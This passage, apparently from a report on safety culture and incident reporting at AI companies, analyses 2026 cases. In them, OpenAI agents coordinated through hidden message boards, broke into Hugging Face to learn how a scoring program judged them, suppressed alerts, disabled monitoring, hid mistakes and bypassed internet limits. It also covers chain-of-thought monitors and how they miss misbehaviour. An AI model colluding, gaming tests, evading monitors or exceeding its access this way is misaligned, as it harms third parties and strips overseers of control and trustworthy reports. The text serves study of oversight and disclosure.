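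OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", according to People Matters. The company said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. It had some evidence for this, having cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier after the model did poorly in alignment tests, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The cancellation does not refute Robinson, because a company can stop a bad release and still work at a pace that makes bad releases more likely.

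Other people who left had made similar complaints. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his view that safety culture had lost out to those products. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with safety as its stated purpose, has critics too. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher there, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had constantly felt pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September. Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither was acting responsibly.

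French-Owen's account was more favorable. He wrote that safety mattered more at OpenAI than outsiders might guess, and that many people worked on it. They spent more time on practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than on the danger of AI systems seeking power. He too described a sprint, seven weeks of late nights and weekends to release the coding tool Codex, but he recalled it with some pride. Engineers can be excited by a pace that safety specialists consider reckless.

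These accounts come from people who chose to speak, not from a representative sample. Someone who resigns in protest has reason to emphasise what was wrong. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak was his own. Current employees have jobs and often company shares to protect. The critics also read one another's statements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had formed their views independently. Still, Robinson was in a good position to know how much time his team had, and OpenAI's published reply does not address that point.

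### Moving the safety team

Leaders also show their priorities by where they place safety staff and how often they move them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had repeated the story without asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web updated its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic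 model risks* (2026). Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are responsible for the separate risks, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists.

Spreading safety work across teams has advantages. Colleagues may file warnings with a central team and then forget them, and its members may be far from the people who build the models. A biologist who sits with the engineers can raise a concern before they make a decision. But specialists inside a product team may depend on a manager who wants to launch. They may also see only their own part of the risk, which is how Vaughan's structural secrecy begins. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in August, so the new arrangement did not prevent restraint, but the company has not said who made that decision.

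Frequent reorganisation does harm whichever arrangement is better. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams, Leike's and one that studied whether the world was ready for very capable AI. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Each move can separate safety specialists from the engineers who had learned to trust them. At Eastern University, the coordinators built their authority by answering scientists' questions week after week, which is difficult for someone who changes teams every few months.

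### Who pays for raising a problem?

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology company employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The paper describes three obstacles: colleagues organised their work around product launches, managers rewarded results they could count, and reorganisations kept breaking up the relationships ethics staff relied on. These employees had little formal authority, so they had to persuade people one at a time. Raising a problem was a considerable personal risk, especially for those from marginalised groups.

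Ordinary engineers faced a similar risk. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 people. Many easily recognised problems but lacked the power to act on them. Those who depended on their employer for a visa or health insurance had more to lose by objecting. Both studies relied on volunteers and could not show how common retaliation was. They also covered ethics in general, including privacy and military work, rather than focusing on dangerous behaviour by models.

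A well-known dispute at Google shows how hard it can be for colleagues to judge such a case. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, objected when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Google said the paper had not met its standards. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

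OpenAI's staff faced a similar uncertainty in October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had violated its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. That may be true, and a company has to protect its secrets, but colleagues who cannot see the evidence may become more cautious about including sensitive details in a report. A company could reduce this effect by stating clearly which internal and external reports its rules allow.

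### Proposed norms for research groups

Individual groups have so far mostly set their own rules for AI safety work, but several researchers have proposed rules for the field. Navaie's code of July 2026 has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and companies would score research on each principle at one of three levels, but the code would not certify any AI system as safe. It also has four levels of disclosure, so a company could let an outsider check a claim without publishing dangerous or confidential details.

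Navaie tested the scoring on eight published papers, and the scores agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but not that research improves when they do. Navaie also recognises that the first group to adopt the code would be at a disadvantage, because it would publish more slowly and admit more doubts than its competitors in a field that rewards speed and novelty. He therefore looks to institutions that could require every group to adopt it.

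Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it at short notice, without help from AI. The team must be able to explain how it designed the system and why, but not the inner workings of the model, which nobody fully understands. If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until somebody understands it. The company must not punish individuals for a failure.

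Auditors could not examine every project, but they could detect a general decline with a modest random sample. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. No company has tried these audits, and the auditors would need deep access and a lot of expertise. But managers could learn from the results whether anyone still understands what their teams are building, which they can't learn by counting merged pull requests.

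## What have incidents at AI companies shown about review and reporting inside them?

AI companies have not tried comprehension audits, but since 2025 several of them have had to explain publicly why their existing checks failed. They wrote most of these explanations themselves, often after users, journalists or another company had noticed the problem. The explanations tend to describe the model's behaviour in more detail than the staff's, but they are still the best evidence available of how review and reporting work inside an AI company.

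### The testers who doubted GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, praised their bad ideas, reinforced their doubts and anger, and sometimes urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained how this had got past its reviewers.

OpenAI staff had run automatic tests on the update and tried it on a small share of users, with good results. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought it felt slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it before release, although its researchers had been discussing the danger for a while. The company let the users' approval outweigh the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. Staff changed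 the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The testers reported what they had noticed to the people in charge, but they had only an impression, and the figures were good. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position on the evening before the Challenger launch. OpenAI promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to treat bad behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the figures looked good.

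This will be hard to apply, because testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well. A company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. But a company could give anyone with such a doubt another day or two to find the cause.

### Grok's unreviewed instructions

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a change to the chatbot Grok reached users after bypassing the company's review process for prompts. On 14 May 2025, Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa to people on the social network X who had asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI announced that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model is given before each conversation, at about 3:15 a.m. California time.

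xAI already had reason to know that staff could skip this review. In February 2025, users had discovered that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made that change without asking anyone. The company reversed it, but three months later one person could still do much the same thing.

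After the second incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Software that blocks unapproved changes is a much stronger safeguard than a rule telling people to ask first, but it can't improve the reviewers' judgement. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks after an update that was live for 16 hours. xAI blamed the update's code and instructions, and this time it did not claim that anyone had evaded review.

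### Scores for private reasoning

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its scoring programs had read some models' chains of thought. Company policy forbids this, and outsiders had little chance of noticing it. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* (2026), a post in an online community, the affected models included some that OpenAI had already released. The company found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor. It sent its analysis to three outside groups, including Redwood Research.

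This is close to what safety researchers hope for when they ask for reports of near misses. OpenAI disclosed an error that had done no obvious harm and let relevant experts challenge its conclusions. However, no check between training and release had caught the error. The company had a rule against scoring the chain of thought, but evidently no reliable way to detect when a training run broke it.

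### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that later attacked Hugging Face began by breaking a rule that nobody was checking. They were supposed to work alone, but one of them left the first note in OpenAI's shared package store on 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A team noticed this message board in late May and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. News of the message board did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident.

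By 4 July the agents were using the store so heavily that it broke down. The next day, security staff opened an incident. They closed a route agents had used to gain extra privileges, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the store. Rebuilding it also happened to erase the agents' messages. Staff then resumed the cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

The security team had responded quickly to what it thought was a software fault. It did not yet understand that agents had been cooperating across separate runs for weeks. Before letting the tests continue, someone who knew what the other team had seen in May would have had good reason to ask why the store had broken down.

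Hugging Face noticed the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contacted the local police about the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, and told the public on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff made the connection to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and the company announced it the next day.

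OpenAI could have found out sooner. It had programs that read models' chains of thought and flag misbehaviour, and it ran them on many of its largest training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. It had also switched off protections that its customers' models have. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because it improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

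The test was also faulty. It had 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible because of mistakes by the test's designers, and the agents that got them kept looking for another way to pass. A reviewer who checked earlier results could have seen that more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and asked what a very persistent agent would do with them.

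OpenAI has since written clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the people on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

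The 30-minute rule gives them much the same backing as a sailor has on a flight deck. But it applies only after an alert, so it would not have helped the team that saw the message board in May.

### Six days at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still investigating, it invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI’s offices over three visits.

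The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, some of them extremely long. This was far too much for them to read, so they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Those 700 agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program would judge them. Stealing answers was probably not the main motive, because the agents had already worked out how to produce them.

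OpenAI cooperated with the investigators in important ways. They had planned a single two-day visit, but the company invited them back twice. The second invitation was to give them a fuller set of transcripts, after they had pointed out gaps. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

But OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work, and it allowed at most 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

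They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They acknowledge that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but stand by their conclusions. Britain's enquiry into maternal deaths similarly depended on doctors' goodwill.

The independent review examined the agents' conduct well, but it does not show whether the staff who saw warning signs in May, or the people who restarted the tests in July, acted reasonably. To determine that, the reviewers would have needed interviews about who knew what and the freedom to publish the answers.

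### The German wiki

A different group of OpenAI's agents, which had to answer timed questions by searching the web, used a German wiki to pass one another answers. The site, DseWiki, was for software developers and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents first managed to write to it on 24 May and left roughly 17,000 posts there. They stopped writing to it four days before the start of the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine.

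A moderator of the wiki noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would. The posts stopped the next day. OpenAI did not discuss the incident publicly until 5 September, the day after outside researchers published their findings.

Those researchers, led by a safety group called the Nightingale Collective, had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, two researchers found the activity by searching the open web. Reuters reported the story the same day. According to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while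 they dealt with the aftermath of Hugging Face.

Some employees apparently wanted to speak. Unnamed staff told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not answer the claim about executives. Outsiders cannot check these anonymous accounts, but if they are right, staff knew about the problem and leaders were dealing with it, yet reports of it went no further than the company.

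OpenAI gave its reasons in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026). It had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it in papers and in the documents that accompany new models. The break-in at Hugging Face had compromised another company's security, so staff followed the usual procedure for a security incident. They thought the wiki resembled other cases of misalignment that OpenAI had already described.

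The label mattered because staff who treat an event as a security incident have to contact the people affected and decide quickly what to tell the public, whereas they can write up a research finding when they have time. The distinction did not help the wiki's moderator, who was left to clean up thousands of posts.

In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers from visits to the wiki that OpenAI knew about it before the Hugging Face break-in, and complains that the company kept the subject out of the METR and Redwood investigation. The choice of 26 June as a starting date has an innocent explanation, since that was also the day agents first gained administrator control of OpenAI's package store. But if the June visitors were OpenAI employees, someone at the company knew two weeks before the store broke down that agents were using shared sites to cooperate.

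### Had OpenAI got used to the warning signs?

Vaughan's normalisation of deviance is an obvious explanation for all this. It requires more than missed warnings, however, because people have to see the departures from the standard and come to accept them. OpenAI's staff had seen several by the time of the break-in:

| When staff saw it in 2026 | What they saw | How OpenAI treated it |
|---|---|---|
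| 25 May | A model used somebody's exposed access key without permission | Published it as a misalignment report in September |
| Late May | Agents left messages and reached the internet against the rules | Did not bring it to the leaders who handled the July incident |
| Before July's tests | A model built for long tasks got around limits during internal use | Paused access, added safeguards and then restored access |
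| 21 June, if the visitors were staff | Agents cooperated on the German wiki | Considered it similar to misalignment it had already described |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the package store | Repaired it as a security problem and resumed testing |
| 9 July | Models in training wrote instructions to hide mistakes from users | Published it as a misalignment report in September |

The wiki incident fits Vaughan's theory best. OpenAI did not announce it because it resembled earlier cases, and familiarity had reassured NASA's engineers in the same way.

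OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks posted results to a public site despite instructions to report them only on the company's internal messaging system. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. Staff paused access to the model, turned its failures into new tests and built a monitor that could interrupt it.

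Still, the company took the episode as proof that its approach worked. It published the account on 20 July, the day its staff connected their agents to Hugging Face, and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That claim covered one model under close supervision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such monitor, so success in one part of the company gave no assurance about the other.

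The theory is worst at explaining the response to the most important signs. There is no evidence that the team that saw the message board in late May considered it acceptable. The security staff in July clearly thought they had a serious problem, but they didn't have the other team's information, which is closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy. There was also little time for anyone to get used to the signs, since two months passed between the first note and the break-in, while NASA had years to get used to damaged O-rings.

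OpenAI has offered a simpler explanation. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that the models had improved faster than the company expected and that it had lacked sufficient security controls. Fried and Sabin add that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Both points are probably true, but neither explains why a warning seen in May had not reached the right people by July.

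The explanations call for different remedies. If staff had grown used to misbehaviour, OpenAI would need people less used to it to decide what is acceptable. If the information was not where the right staff would see it, a single list of odd events that research and security staff both read would help more. Messages from the team that noticed the board in May could show which explanation is right, but nobody outside OpenAI has published them.

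### Anthropic's test failures

OpenAI's culture can't be the whole explanation either, because Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured. The cases went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

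On 31 August, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. At both companies, tests meant to measure risk had become dangerous, and both interrupted work once they understood this.

Both were also slow to tell the public. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI disclosed misalignment incidents months after they happened. None of these companies had a published deadline for disclosing them. Delays this long have become common enough that one company's internal politics are unlikely to explain them.

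### OpenAI's rules for reporting misalignment

OpenAI gave itself deadlines in the framework it published on 16 September 2026. Until then, it conceded, its disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than they should have been, and it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. Fried and Sabin and Gulf News explain how the new process works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected misalignment incident.
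2. Safety and alignment staff examine what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether OpenAI should tell the public.
3. They put the case on one of three tracks. If it is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish a report within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is 12 business days. A larger investigation has no fixed limit.
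4. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident, but whom the reviewers have overruled, can take the matter to senior leadership.

OpenAI can publish a report before it has fixed the behaviour, issue a first notice while it is still investigating, or delay details for legal or security reasons. A published report covers what happened, any harm it caused and how the company found out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

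The most serious cases are likely to have no deadline. OpenAI told The Korea Times that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slowest track, which is mainly for complex cases involving third parties (*OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The slower track is reasonable because an affected company may need time to repair its systems before anyone describes the weakness in public, but it makes the optional first notice especially important.

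OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In two cases, models wrote themselves instructions to ignore their normal limits or hide mistakes. In the others, models used an access key without permission, put files on the public internet or exchanged messages across separate training runs. OpenAI warned that these were individual cases and did not show how often its models misbehave.

OpenAI has much to improve in how quickly it detects and publishes incidents. According to Financial Express, it discovered at least three of the cases on 25 May, about 80 working days before it published them. Even the most recent case, discovered on 9 August, went unpublished for more than five weeks. Detection took even longer for the earliest incident, in October 2025, when a model uploaded a file so that it could cite it. OpenAI seems to have discovered this only in May, and a publication deadline would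 not have shortened that seven-month delay.

### Who decides what qualifies?

Critics object that OpenAI still decides what the public hears. Its staff choose the track, its leaders hear the appeal, and no outsider sees the cases they reject. Mowshowitz argues that disclosure of rogue AI activity has to be mandatory, because a company that has just kept one incident quiet should not decide whether to disclose the next. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, gave Nolan a similar argument for expanding the law.

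OpenAI's reporting criteria could let a similar case go unreported again. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) says that OpenAI will give priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions about safety. A reviewer could have applied those criteria to the wiki and decided, as OpenAI did, that it was nothing new. The case for publishing another report weakens as a model repeats the same misbehaviour, though the repetition may be the most worrying fact about it. Publishing a count of repeated cases would partly solve this.

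In the framework's defence, OpenAI says it favours transparency when an incident's importance is uncertain, and it plans to write more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Some selection is unavoidable, since models produce odd output all the time and a public list of every case would bury the important ones. Hospitals that collected every report had the same problem. But OpenAI has no way for outsiders to check its selection. They could read a random sample of the rejected cases, without publishing them, and say whether the company had been fair.

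The appeal is the most useful part for a researcher who disagrees with her managers, because it lets her pursue her concern without breaking a rule. But it ends with senior leadership, who have the most to lose from an embarrassing report. The employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki said executives were the ones who wanted silence.

### Disclosures since September

OpenAI's practice improved soon afterwards, at least in one case. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI published an account by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This met the six-day limit for the simplest cases. The company also paused training and testing of its most capable models, and resumed training on 1 October.

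Older incidents were still coming out in late September, when the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI now keeps a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, with updates for July, August and September. The company explains there that it first understood the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security issue and only later as the result of misaligned models. A page like this is useful because readers can see how the company's view of an incident changed, which they often can't see in a single finished report.

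### Reviews between stages of development

Reporting helps only after something has happened. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), OpenAI also proposed that developers should have to make a structured, written case for safety before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.

These documents are modelled on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI treats them as a goal it has not yet reached, because each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted, while engineers who write a safety case for a reactor know much more about how it will behave.

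The company described its wider system on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into three stages. The main safeguard changes at each one:

| Stage | Who or what the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No live internet for frontier training | Isolated environments with limited permissions |
| Internal deployment | Staff, and where they allow it the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Tests of alignment, system safeguards and close monitoring |
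| External deployment | Customers and the public | Protection against misuse and misalignment at large scale |

OpenAI acknowledges that collecting stronger evidence of alignment throughout training will slow its releases, but thinks the added confidence is worth the delay. The move from research to internal deployment deserves particular care. That stage still feels like research because no customer can use the model yet, but staff may already be connecting it to the company's messages and code.

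A system called Control Room enforces some of these rules. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026) explains that every research job has its own identity in the system, and that a model needs the system's permission to produce more output. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. Staff or another model that monitors the training can order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models cannot continue until it works again.

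This puts the burden of proof back on the team that wants to run an agent, where NASA had failed to keep it for launches before Challenger. The team has to justify the run first, and work stops by default when the safety system breaks. This also prevents one person from skipping the review, as someone could at xAI, as long as nobody can start a model outside Control Room. OpenAI says it constantly checks for models started that way.

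However, a fast stop helps only once someone or something orders it, so it would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI took eight days to notice that anything was wrong. It is encouraging that a monitor caught the September incident. But these monitors depend partly on models revealing their intentions in their chains of thought, and Nolan reports that OpenAI's tests found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

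The value of the approval also depends on who gives it. Barkett and colleagues wanted people outside the management chain to have the power to stop a release. OpenAI's embedded assessors, whom it announced two days before the November post, could provide an outside opinion, but they must involve the company before having substantive talks with employees it has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

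### Internal reporting at other companies

OpenAI had written procedures before any of this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers detecting critical safety incidents, investigating them and reporting them to outsiders. The agents left their first note in the same month. Staff may not have recognised that a message in a package store could be the start of a critical incident. The September framework lowers the threshold, because an employee only has to suspect that a model has misbehaved.

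Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable, staff could anonymously report that the company was breaking the policy. Reports went to the executive responsible for the policy, or to the board if they concerned that executive's conduct. Anthropic also promised to protect staff who made reports against retaliation.

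The two arrangements would work for different problems. A researcher at Anthropic could use the anonymous channel if managers skipped a test they had promised to run. An odd line in a model's summary breaks no company promise, so OpenAI's framework suits it better, though that framework is less suited to a complaint about the leaders who would hear the appeal.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to have an internal channel through which certain employees can anonymously report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must update them every month on what it is doing about the danger. The monthly updates are a sensible requirement, because regular replies seem to have encouraged doctors to report incidents. But the threshold for reporting is high. The German wiki would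 hardly have met it, and for the first message board to meet it, the researcher who saw it in May would have had to foresee what the agents would do in July.

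## How do AI companies share incidents, and who checks their accounts?

A company that catches its agents leaving one another messages can warn other developers, notify a government, or repair the system and carry on. People often talk about these as though they were one activity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes them:

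- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange of knowledge about safety among developers, researchers and governments. It is usually voluntary and does not wait for something to go wrong.
- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to a government body after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

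A company can do well at one of these and neglect the others. OpenAI's staff responded quickly to an incident in July by rebuilding their overloaded package store, but no other company learned anything from it.

### What the Forum's members share

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about serious risks from their models. Six companies have tried it out: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The information has to belong to one of three categories:

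- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.
- Threats, such as a group that is trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A company that receives such information may use it only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted purposes, including better tests, safeguards, monitoring and incident response plans. This restriction addresses the worry that a competitor who learns how a safeguard failed may also learn how the model works. The Forum says it has also made legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

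The Forum reports that the first year's results were promising and that shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies. Outsiders cannot check this because the brief gives no figures or examples, whereas NASA can point to specific fixes, such as a repainted taxiway or a corrected chart. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also found it unclear how members used the agreement. It saw no public evidence that xAI, which is not one of the six companies, systematically shared such information with others.

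The agreement may not cover an ordinary misalignment incident. If a model in training writes itself an instruction to hide mistakes from the user, a company could call this a weakness that compromises the model's intended functionality. But the Forum's examples of weaknesses are mostly ways for people to attack or trick a model, and its third category covers abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company could therefore probably find a category for the incident if it wanted to share it, but could also easily argue that none applied.

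That gap is awkward because the Forum itself recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings. It published this advice on 12 May 2026, the day one of OpenAI's agents left its first note in the package store. The Forum plans to add more companies and explore sharing with governments, but having more members would help little with such notes unless they agreed the notes were worth sharing.

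### What the law requires

Few governments require AI companies to report incidents. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) counted four jurisdictions with a mandate specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the European Union, South Korea and California. New York's governor signed a similar law the following month.

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act. The EU has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

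| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, disrupted infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents, which New York's 2026 amendments define much as California does |
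| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in an imminent danger | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What becomes public | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | No general duty to publish the reports | Yearly reports from the new office |
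| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Applies to companies that signed it | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably fall outside California's definition. The state's law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The model that generated an instruction to itself to hide mistakes was going to deceive its users rather than its developer.

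OpenAI disclosed a closer case in October. It had discovered that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether California's law applies depends on whether the agents used deception and how much danger this revealed, and OpenAI would be the first to judge both.

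The European code has lower thresholds. It gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, a category that fits the attack on Hugging Face better than anything in California's definition. But the EU's rules apply to models that a company places on the European market, and the agents ran mostly on a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a lawyer could argue that the code did not apply. California's law is clearer on this point because it covers risks from development and internal use as well as from released products.

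The code also requires more detailed reports, which must include a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and what the company has done in response. The company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the records for at least five years. It must also watch the press, research papers and incident databases for reports of its own incidents, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. A moderator like the one who found 17,000 posts on his German wiki could use such a channel.

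The companies had published little about how they would meet these duties. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information about any at these companies. They may have had internal procedures. OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal response plans and on-call staff, and cited its quick withdrawal of the flattering version of GPT-4o. This is evidence that OpenAI responds to incidents, but a company can do that well without reporting them to a government.

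### How much should companies have to report?

The Forum argues for narrow, precisely defined duties. If governments ask for too much, officials may miss serious cases among trivial ones. If the definitions are vague, companies will interpret them differently and their reports won't be comparable. Companies may also share less with one another if an informal warning can trigger a legal duty to report. Short deadlines can produce unreliable accounts because companies have not yet worked out what happened. Requiring reports also does not give a government enough staff to act on them.

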